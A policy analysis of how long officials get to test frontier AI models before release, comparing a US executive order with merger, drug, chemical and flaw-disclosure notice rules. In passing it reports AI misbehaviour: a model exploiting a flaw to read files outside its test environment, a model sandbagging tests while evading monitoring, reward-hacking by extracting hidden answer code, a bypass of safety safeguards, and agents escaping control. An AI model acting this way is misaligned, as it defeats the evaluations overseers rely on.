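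Project Zero has long avoided sharing its reports with a favoured group before publication, even one whose members use the affected product. It found that these arrangements led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Leaks are a smaller problem with a hosted model because partners never hold the weights. Choosing the partners is a bigger problem because it determines whose software gets repaired first, and the executive order gives the government a part in that choice.

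Anthropic also could not control how long the head start lasted. Unlike a disclosure deadline, which falls on a known date, it would end when somebody else released a model that was about as capable. In July Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to five months earlier. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, defenders had until about August or September 2026.

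They did not necessarily need all that time to find flaws. Repairs were the slow part, as the maintainers' requests to Anthropic show. A government that wants to give defenders a head start would therefore need to base the length of the head start on how quickly they can patch, which may have little to do with how long officials need to test the model. Under the executive order, most of that patching would happen in the open-ended partner stage.

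The May draft of that order set a 90-day limit, the same as Project Zero's. The drafters may have borrowed the figure, but this is unproven, and the match is weak evidence because the notice periods for new chemicals and many medical devices are also 90 days. The draft's limit also applied to officials, whereas Project Zero's applies to the software maker, which has 90 days to fix a flaw.

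## How much testing fits into a notice window

Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a model, compared with 90 in the May draft and the 14 that some industry officials wanted. In most published cases since 2025, outside testers had about a week.

### Reported access times

The table's entries up to April 2026 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, who collected access times from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The last two entries come from METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't give the length of access, and Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.

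| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time | Subject, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July, three weeks of work | Software tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks from 4 November | Software and AI research tasks |
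| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Included 2–3 days or more of simulated attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April | Biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (partners) | METR | No length given | Software tasks |
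| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | AISI | 10–13 November | Attacks on a simulated network |

Of the ten tests with a listed length, seven lasted eight days or less, and none reached 30. Lowering the ceiling from 90 days to 30 would not have shortened any of these tests, but a floor of 14 days would have lengthened most of them.

The list may not be typical, because many testers never say how long they had. Anthropic, for example, describes weeks of testing before Fable 5 without giving dates. Some earlier models also had longer tests. Outside testers worked on versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before OpenAI released it in May 2024.

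A developer can also leave a tester out entirely. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Another outside partner did test the model and, according to Anthropic, saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its closed test environment. Anthropic rated this a low-severity incident.

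The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most of the serious risks it covers. That is four weeks, so it would fit into 30 days if the developer handed over a finished model on the first day and nothing went wrong.

Testing can go wrong, as METR recorded in its log of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November.

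In those two weeks METR mainly measured the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities. It did not look at persuasion or at help with biological weapons.

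### AISI's four-day network test

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a prepared tester can learn in a few days. The institute let a pre-release version attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had deliberately planted a way into an earlier simulation but not into this one, so the models had to find their own without human help.

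| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. Running them one after another would take nearly eight days, so AISI presumably ran several at once.

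The test was quick because AISI had already spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. A government that started building such a network when a model arrived would probably not finish even within a 90-day window.

Such a network also goes out of date quickly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier simulation that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By November two models were beating Zero Energy every time, although AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. Once every new model passes a simulation, AISI needs another one to tell which model is more dangerous.

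Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out limits of the test: the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. The result is still useful to officials who want to warn hospitals and banks, because they need to know what the model can do if somebody gets past its safeguards or steals it.

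AISI published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after the release. It may have told OpenAI and other parts of government sooner, but outsiders who wanted to prepare for the model had no public results before its release.

### Results that take longer

Showing that a model can do something takes much less time than showing that it can't. One successful break-in proves that the model can do it. A model that fails 12 times in a row might still succeed fairly often, because a model with a 22% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 12 about one time in 20. Better tools or instructions might also raise its chances later.

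The model may also hide what it can do during tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test. A failed attack in a short window is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

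Apollo Research, which tests for deception among other things, received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

The times in the next table come from actual cases, so a better-staffed tester might do some of this work faster.

| Work | Time taken | Shortest of the three windows it fits |
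|---|---|---|
| Finding a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking | 6 hours | 14 days |
| Running GPT-6.2 Astra on an existing network simulation | 4 days | 14 days |
| Measuring GPT-5's ability at software tasks | 3 weeks | 30 days |
| Reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days | 30 days, barely |
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months | None |

The 29 days run from the date of Anthropic's report, 11 February 2026, to the review by METR (2026) on 12 March. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for five weeks. A second review by METR (2026), of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, appeared on 8 May, more than two months after the February report it assessed.

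Studies with human participants also take longer, because researchers have to recruit people, have some work with the model and others without it, and compare the results. Those results can contradict the automated scores. METR ran such a study with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found little or no gain in productivity, even though models of the time could complete many hour-long programming tasks alone. To assess a biological risk, officials would similarly want to know how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, which a written test cannot show.

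Suppose such a study needs four weeks to recruit people, eight weeks of laboratory work and two weeks of analysis. That is 98 days, too long even for a 90-day window. If the researchers recruited everyone before the model arrived, the remaining work would take 70 days, still too long for a 30-day window.

Extra days help less when the test no longer gives a reliable measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR put its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and beyond 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other scores that OpenAI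 supplied.

METR also thinks that no ordinary test before release can show whether a model has merely learned to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitoring. Finding that out requires deep access to the developer's own systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment that was not tied to any launch, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information than usual. METR wants periodic assessments like this to become normal across the industry. They would suit risks from internal use better than assessments timed to a release.

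### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers often see an earlier version, called a checkpoint, which can differ greatly from the released model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. But the later checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

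Safeguards can change faster than abilities. AISI found one technique that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked, The Decoder reports. OpenAI also adjusted when GPT-6.2 refuses risky requests, after its own tests showed that the model had become easier to trick. A change like that would have little effect on the Zero Energy result, since AISI had switched the safeguards off, but it could make an earlier test of the safeguards obsolete.

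It seems better to let the developer change the model during the window, then repeat the quick tests on the final version, than to freeze the model when the window opens. A freeze would solve the mismatch, but it would also stop the developer from fixing problems the testers found. Another run on Zero Energy would cost a few hundred dollars at most and take a day or two. A study with human participants would be harder to repeat, so officials would have to judge whether its results still applied. They could also agree on permitted changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

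A longer notice window gives officials more time to test a model, but the model they test may differ more from the one people will use. A developer that must submit a model 90 days before release can either hold a finished model for three months or submit an unfinished one and keep changing it.

### How the windows compare with the pace of releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to the model list in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), and GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-5.6 Sol went to partners on 26 June. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives 3 September for GPT-6 Astra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. The table shows how much of each interval the three windows would fill.

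| Interval | Days | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol (average of two intervals) | 57 | 25% | 53% | 159% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 69 | 20% | 43% | 130% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 | 19% | 40% | 120% |
| Average, March to November | 64 | 22% | 47% | 140% |

The gap before GPT-6 Astra shrinks to 56 days if counted from GPT-5.6's general release on 9 July. The gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was longer, at 84 days, but still under 90 days.

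Despite these percentages, OpenAI could still release models as often with a 90-day wait. Each release would come later, but the company could train the next model while officials tested the current one. The testing windows would overlap, however. A 90-day window for GPT-6.2 Astra would have opened on 19 August, about two weeks before GPT-6 Astra was released, so officials would have had both models to test at once.

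Customers would lose more from the delay when models improve quickly, because after 90 days the developer would often already have a better model internally. The public would also have more time to prepare, unless another developer released an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Staff and fees

CAISI has a staff of about 30 and testing agreements with five companies. If each company released flagship models as often as OpenAI does, CAISI would receive about 28 a year. With a 30-day window, it would be testing two or three models at any time, with roughly 13 people on each. With 90 days, it would be testing about seven at once, with only four people on each. A longer window would not add staff hours per model, but it would allow tests that need a long time and few staff.

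CAISI can get help from other agencies through TRAINS, a task force it oversees that draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. TRAINS is meant to respond quickly, and its testers can get models with few or no safeguards. The government has not said how much of these agencies' time the task force can use.

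The older regulators are far larger than CAISI. The FDA has over 30 times as many unfilled jobs as CAISI has staff. Even large regulators can be slow, as the EPA's backlog of chemical reviews shows. The merger agencies stop reviewing most deals after a first look, and a small AI office could do the same by reserving its longer tests for the few models that scored highly on quick ones.

Fees help the older regulators keep up with their workload. A company that reports a merger pays a filing fee, which rises with the size of the deal, and drug companies pay user fees to the FDA. When more companies file, the agencies collect more money. AI developers pay no published fee for government testing, so CAISI's workload can grow without a budget increase.

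In 2018 the EPA introduced a fee of $16,000 for new chemicals. The same fee charged on 28 models would raise less than $450,000 a year. If CAISI wanted 30 more testers at $300,000 each, including their computing costs, it would need $9 million, or about $320,000 per model. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a university or a small company releasing an open model might not be able to, so the fee would probably have to depend on the developer's size.

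Fees can also give the companies that pay them some influence, as they do over the FDA's review goals. According to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations to avoid relying on their money, but accepts free access and computing credits.

### CISA's late access to Mythos Preview

A notice window is of little use to an agency that cannot get access to the model. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, obtained full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June 2026, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic had announced the model in April and shared it with about 50 organisations. A 30-day window starting from the announcement would have closed in May, before CISA had full access.

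Trump signed the executive order only in June, so CISA did not miss a legal deadline. It is also unclear who caused the delay. Even after getting the model, the agency had no clear guidance from the White House, so faster access might not have led to faster action.

Many of the organisations that CISA helps to protect would have the same difficulty. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that early access is wasted on defenders who lack the staff and money to use it. A hospital or water utility has to check that a new tool won't disrupt its operations, and may have to compete with banks for the few people who can do that. Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. They cite a federal programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital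 systems, with one team building a digital copy of a hospital for testing. Most of that work has to start well before any particular model arrives.

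## One model release under each set of rules

An agency with enough testers still needs some way to act on what they find. The table compares what the main rules allow.

| | AI order | Large merger | Drug trial | Priority drug review | New chemical | Radio equipment | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer volunteers a model above a classified threshold | Deal above $133.9 million, with exemptions | Plan to test a drug on people | Application to sell a drug | Plan to make or import a chemical not on the inventory | Plan to sell a transmitter | Somebody finds a flaw |
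| Recipient of notice | Federal agencies | FTC and Justice Department | FDA | FDA | EPA | Private certification body | Software maker |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days, then 6 months | 90 days | None set | 90 days, or as few as 30 |
| Floor or ceiling | Ceiling | Floor | Floor | Ceiling, as a goal | Floor for notice, ceiling for the decision | Neither | Ceiling |
| Extension | None | Second request, or refiling | Clinical hold | 3 months for a major amendment | Agreed suspension, or up to 90 days for good cause | Pre-approval guidance, with no deadline | Finder's choice |
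| Power to stop | None | Court injunction | Clinical hold | Refusal | Restriction or ban | Refusal | None |
| Default at expiry | Release may go ahead | Deal may close | Trial may start | No sale | No production | No sale without a grant | Finder publishes |
| Penalty for going early | None | Up to $53,088 a day | Trial is illegal | Sale is illegal | Production is illegal | Sale is illegal | None |
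| Powers afterwards | None in the order | Lawsuit | Hold at any time | Warnings or withdrawal | Limits in an order, rules on new uses | Setting aside or revoking the grant | None |

Medical devices on the 510(k) route resemble priority drugs, but with a 90-day goal.

### A release planned for spring 2027

Suppose a developer gives officials a complete file and access to a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. It plans to release the model to partners on 31 March, 30 days after filing, and to sell access to the public on 30 April, 60 days after filing. The model stays on the developer's servers throughout.

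On day 20, Sunday 21 March, testers find that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Where the rules let officials demand more information or better safeguards, they do so on Monday 22 March, and the developer answers in full on Friday 30 April.

The next table gives the earliest date the developer could lawfully release the model to anyone outside the company. The exceptions are the drug-trial notice, which covers only the partners, and priority review, which covers only sale to the public. The dates for flaw disclosure come from custom.

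| Rules | If officials never respond | If officials respond on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| AI order | 1 March | 1 March |
| Merger wait | 1 April | 2 June, if nobody sues |
| Drug-trial notice | 31 March | When the FDA lifts its hold (reply due by 30 May) |
| Priority drug review | No date | On approval (goal of 30 October) |
| Chemical notice | No date | On the EPA's decision (due by 8 July) |
| Equipment certification | No date | On the day of the grant |
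| Flaw disclosure, 90 days | 30 May | 30 May |
| Flaw disclosure, 30 days | 31 March | 31 March |

### Three rules with 30 days

The AI order never bars a release, so the developer could lawfully launch the model on the day it hands over the file. The developer waits until 31 March only because it planned to launch then.

On day 20, officials could warn the developer, ask it to delay, and use their say in choosing the partners to favour organisations with the most to repair. They would have ten days before the partners got the model and 40 before the public did. They could use some of that time to help the defenders who are hardest to reach. In the same order, the White House tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

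To have the model withdrawn on day 30 or later, officials would need a power from outside the order, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June 2026.

The merger wait also lasts 30 days but ends on a slightly different date. The first day of the wait is the day after filing, and the wait ends at 11:59 p.m. on the 30th day (FTC, 2017). That is Wednesday 31 March, so the developer may release the model on Thursday 1 April. Its planned partner release would be a day early and could cost it $53,088. The developer would have to work out the end date from the calendar, because the agencies give no formal notice of clearance (Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, 2026).

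Officials could prevent the release on 1 April by issuing a second request on 22 March, which stops the count. Under the U.S. Code, the developer could ask a senior official from outside the case to decide whether the request was unduly burdensome, but in this example it answers the request by 5 p.m. on 30 April. That starts another 30 days, which would end on Sunday 30 May. Under eCFR's *Transmittal Rules*, a waiting period cannot end on a weekend or public holiday, and Monday 31 May is Memorial Day. The wait therefore ends on Tuesday 1 June, and the developer may release the model on 2 June.

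By then, officials have had the model for 92 days, slightly longer than the limit in the May 2026 draft of the AI order. They would still have to go to court to stop the release altogether. The clearance lasts for one year, so a developer that had not released the model by 1 June 2028 would have to file again. A similar expiry date would make sense for AI, since a developer can change a model a great deal in a year.

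If officials wanted only a few more weeks, the developer could instead withdraw its notice on 31 March and refile on Friday 2 April. The new wait would end on Monday 3 May, because 2 May is a Sunday, and the developer could release the model on 4 May. A company can refile free only once, and only if the deal has not materially changed. A developer that had retrained its model to remove the dangerous ability might therefore have to submit a new notice and pay again.

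Under the drug-trial rules, the partners could start using the model on 31 March if the FDA did nothing. If the FDA ordered a clinical hold on 22 March and the developer answered on 30 April, the agency would have to reply by 30 May. If the reply were late, the partners would have to keep waiting, whereas under the merger rules the developer could go ahead on 2 June without a reply.

Day 30 is also a firmer limit for merger officials than for the FDA. If testers found the problem on day 31, the FDA could still cut off the partners' access.

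### Two rules with 90 days

Day 90 is Sunday 30 May. Under the present chemical rules, the developer cannot release the model without a decision, even after that date. Officials must make one of five findings about the risk and take the action that finding requires, according to EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024).

After the discovery on day 20, officials would probably ask the developer to suspend the review period. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice review period* allows a company to request a pause of up to 15 days orally, but a longer one must be requested in writing. The pause here lasts 39 days, from 22 March to 30 April, so it would need a written request. The review had used 21 of its 90 days before the pause, so the remaining 69 run out on 8 July. If the developer refused to suspend the period, officials could extend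 it for good cause by up to 90 days, from 30 May to 28 August.

They could also settle the matter with an order allowing a restricted release, and the restrictions would continue to apply afterwards.

Before 2016, under the older text in the U.S. Code (2011), the developer could have released the model when the 90 days ended on 30 May if officials had done nothing. To restrict it, officials would have had to propose an order by day 45 (15 April), only 25 days after the testers' discovery.

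Flaw disclosure involves no authority with a decision to make. The nearest equivalent is a developer that warns software makers on 1 March about what its model can do, then releases it when the deadline passes, whether or not they are ready. A 90-day deadline gives 30 May and a 30-day deadline gives 31 March. (Project Zero's deadline for new reports in March 2027 will be 60 days, which would end on 30 April.)

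On day 20, the software makers could start repairs and ask for more time. The 14-day extension in Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* would move the shorter deadline to 14 April, but the developer would decide whether to grant it.

The count could also start with the testers' discovery. Suppose they used the model to find flaws in hospital software and reported them on 21 March. A 30-day deadline would end on 20 April, ten days before the public could use the model to look for the same flaws. A 90-day deadline would end on 19 June, 50 days after the release. The longer deadline would give the software makers more time to fix the flaws, but it would protect hospitals only if the developer postponed the release.

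### Priority review and certification

Under priority drug review, the FDA's 60-day check of the application would end on 30 April, the day the developer had hoped to start selling access. The FDA would then aim to decide within six months, by 30 October, 243 days after the developer applied.

Officials would not need to hurry on day 20 or day 30, because the model could not go on sale without their approval. They could ask for better safeguards. If they treated the developer's answer as a major amendment, the goal date would move to 30 January 2028. In the meantime, partners could use the model under a separate trial notice unless the FDA had ordered a hold.

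Certification could be the quickest route. If a private body took 11 days to check the file, the developer could release the model on 12 March, nine days before the testers found the problem. Officials or the certifier could set aside the grant on or before 11 April, but only if the certifier had been required to measure hacking ability. From 12 April, officials would have to revoke the grant, which takes longer.

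If frontier models were on the list of unusual technologies, the regulator could withhold its agreement on 22 March and would have no deadline for giving an answer.

### If the developer refuses to take part

Now suppose the developer sends no file and sells access to everyone on 1 March. The AI order allows this. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to participate. Officials would have to test the model as ordinary customers, with its safeguards on. Even if they worked just as fast, they would discover its abilities on 21 March, after 20 days of public use. The developer would owe no penalty, though it might worry about an export-control order like the one Anthropic received.

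Under the merger rules, the same 20 days could cost the developer $1,061,760. If the agencies applied to a court, it could also order the developer to file, and would have to extend the waiting period until the developer had substantially complied, according to the U.S. Code.

A developer could instead file on 1 March and then ignore the second request. Its waiting period would never end. After 18 months, on 1 September 2028, the notice would expire and the developer would have to start again.

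A company gains nothing by refusing to cooperate under the drug, chemical or certification rules, because its product stays off the market until somebody approves it, and a drug trial can't start until 30 days after the FDA receives the notice. Officials would need to act only if the developer broke the law.

A developer that ignored the custom of warning software makers first could launch on 1 March, just as it could under the AI order.

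### Why 30 days can mean different things

The length of the period explains little of the difference between these dates. If the AI order allowed up to 90 days instead of 30, the earliest lawful release would still be 1 March. If the merger wait lasted 90 days, release would move from 1 April to 2 June, the same date as with the second request. But a flat 90-day wait would also delay models that raised no concerns.

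The power to extend a wait matters most when testers find something. A developer that kept to its plan under the AI order would release its model on 31 March. Under the merger wait, it would release on 1 April unless officials extended it. On 22 March, merger officials can stop the count, while officials under the AI order can only ask for a delay. The second request and the developer's time to answer it account for all 62 days between 1 April and 2 June.

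The default when a waiting period expires matters most when officials are slow. If they did not answer a chemical notice, the pre-2016 rules would have let the developer release the model on 30 May, but the current rules would not allow release without an answer. Similarly, if officials stayed silent after the developer answered them on 30 April, it could release the model once the merger wait expired, but a clinical hold would remain in place.

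The length of the wait would matter more if the tests took longer. If the testers needed 50 days, they would find the problem on 20 April. The first merger wait would have ended almost three weeks earlier, and officials could no longer issue a second request. A flat 90-day wait would still be running. The FDA could still halt a trial, and the antitrust agencies could still sue, but neither step would help much if the developer had posted the weights on 1 April.

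## Arguments over which regime AI notice should follow

The AI order lets a developer release a model on the day it notifies officials, whereas a process like priority drug review might make it wait eight months. Anyone who recommends an older regime as a pattern for AI is therefore choosing how soon models can be released, as well as a procedure, and is assuming that AI models resemble drugs, mergers or software flaws in the ways that matter.

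### Approval, as for drugs and aircraft

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) was one of the first full plans for AI approval and draws mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could release it and which precautions had to stay in place.

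The argument assumes that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and that competition gives them a reason to skimp on safety. It also assumes that oversight is manageable, because few companies can afford to train such models and they all follow much the same steps. That second assumption has held up fairly well. CAISI, for example, has testing agreements with only five companies.

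Salvador also identifies the biggest difficulty: the regulator would need a complete list of what makes a model safe to release, with a reliable experiment for each item. Engineers know what load a wing must carry, but nobody has a similar list for a model that can write code, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack. Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell were more guarded in "An FDA for AI?" (2024). They thought approval would fit frontier AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define and some of the harms are deeply uncertain.

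Supporters can reply that uncertainty is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator with incomplete evidence could still allow a limited release, as the EPA does with new chemicals. But a vague standard gives officials wide discretion. The EPA became far stricter within four years under the same law, and an AI regulator without a clear list of requirements could be just as inconsistent.

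The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic gave some opponents of requiring approval for AI models a policy they disliked more. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter essay by writers who had argued against Kevin Hassett's idea of licensing models like drugs, which the administration later walked back, objected that officials had stopped a product used by millions without explaining why. The writers still opposed licensing, and suspected that Anthropic would use the episode to ask for it. Only days earlier, the company had called for governments to block dangerous releases.

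Pressure for binding rules grew over the summer, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped human control. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. The coalition wanted models examined more before companies use them internally and before they release them. It did not specify whether developers would have to wait for the results.

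### A short wait and a court, as for mergers

A rule modelled on merger review would be less demanding. The developer would file a notice, wait 30 days and then release the model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. This could work if officials could quickly pick out the few dangerous models and if Congress defined which releases are illegal, which no federal law does at present.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a bill with some of these features. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that it would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design those models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

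The developer would have to go to court to lift a block, whereas merger agencies have to sue before they can stop a deal. The model would presumably stay off the market during the case unless a judge suspended the block. OpenAI released a new flagship about every two months in 2026, so a model could be outdated by the end of a six-month case even if its developer won.

One problem with leaving the decision to judges is that, although they have decided merger cases for decades, they have no experience of assessing whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. Another is that the main evidence might be a classified test score. But judges sometimes examine classified evidence in private, and officials would at least have to set out their reasons to convince one, which the Commerce Department never had to do before it restricted Fable 5.

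A waiting period without power to stop a release would be weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The institute objects that the rule would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The EPA had a similar problem with new chemicals before 2016, fully reviewing only about a fifth of them.

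Even so, compulsory testing would differ considerably from the AI order, because developers could no longer avoid officials altogether. Wollmann found that merger agencies almost stopped investigating smaller deals once companies no longer had to report them. A weak duty to give notice may be worth having if officials would otherwise learn about a model from its launch announcement.

### Public rules for early access, as for software flaws

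In May 2026 Aspen Digital published a proposal by four Comcast employees about the stage when only selected partners have a model. They argued that developers should not decide alone who gets early access to a powerful hacking tool. Their plan, "Responsible Advanced Access", would set public rules on who can apply, what participants must do with their findings, which groups go first, who coordinates them and what happens to anyone who misuses the model. Technical details would stay private.

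Garg and colleagues compare today's private arrangements with the early years of software security, when researchers published flaws without warning and some makers denied the flaws existed. They say agreed rules sped up repairs and protected researchers from legal threats. Private access to AI models could cause similar trouble, since no developer knows all the software that power grids and telephone networks use. A company with early access may also gain an advantage over its competitors.

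One weakness of the comparison with software flaw disclosure is that a flaw report normally goes to the maker that can repair the flaw, while a partner with early access to an AI model can find flaws in everybody's products. Project Zero also found that early sharing with favoured groups has a poor record. The proposal partly meets this objection by expanding access in phases and requiring partners to handle the model securely and share what they learn. Public criteria would also let a hospital or water company see why it had been left out.

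Comcast would probably qualify for early access under its employees' criteria, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the case for openness doesn't depend on that interest. Stan reports that more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also called for openness, asking the White House to publish its secret framework.

The proposal sets no length for any phase and states that it needs no new licensing regime. It would help officials who want defenders to repair their systems before a model becomes widely available, but it offers little to those who conclude that the model should not be released at all.

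### No fixed wait

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes compulsory clearance because it expects officials to abuse the power. Its main evidence is the government's treatment of Anthropic. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. The export order followed a few months later, with no published criteria, while Anthropic was still fighting the label in court.

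The institute also argues that export controls suit physical goods, which inspectors can count and trace. An online service has no warehouse to inspect, and a user can hide their location. This objection applies well to a ban on foreign users, which Anthropic could not enforce, but poorly to a rule aimed at the developer, since Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The June order is strong evidence against letting officials stop a model whenever they like, but much weaker evidence against a fixed wait, because the order had no waiting period, no published standard and no set date for a decision. A 30-day wait with a published standard and a set decision date might have been easier for Anthropic to plan around.

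R Street could reply that such rules rarely stay narrow. The FCC's system for testing radio interference, for example, now keeps some foreign-made products off the market unless their makers plan to manufacture in the United States. If an office could delay every frontier model, a president could likewise use it to press developers to meet unrelated demands.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) accepts that the government may need to stop a model and proposes limits on how it does so. The criteria would be public, and CAISI would conduct safety reviews. The Commerce Department's export office could act only on CAISI's written finding, which Congress would receive within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

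The 30-day limit would not have ended the restrictions on Fable 5 sooner, because Commerce lifted them after 18 days. Published criteria and an appeal would probably have made more difference. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if officials can use it to restrict their products. That is a serious problem for voluntary notice, and compulsory notice would solve only part of it, because a developer could still send officials as little as the law allowed.

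### Do AI models fit the older patterns?

All these proposals depend on officials being able to measure a danger before release, which supporters sometimes take for granted. Officials can partly do this for hacking, as Britain's AI Security Institute showed when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. They are much further from measuring whether a model would help a beginner make a pathogen or has learned to hide its behaviour.

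The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before the chamber, would have outside assessors judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The assessors would have to consider the probability and size of both, which can be demanding to measure. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $5 billion and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The risk would outweigh the benefits if the disaster's probability were above 0.5%, but no current test could distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%.

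Powers to act after release matter only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once its weights are public. Even with a hosted model, withdrawal does not undo an attack already carried out. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report but no waiting period after its publication.

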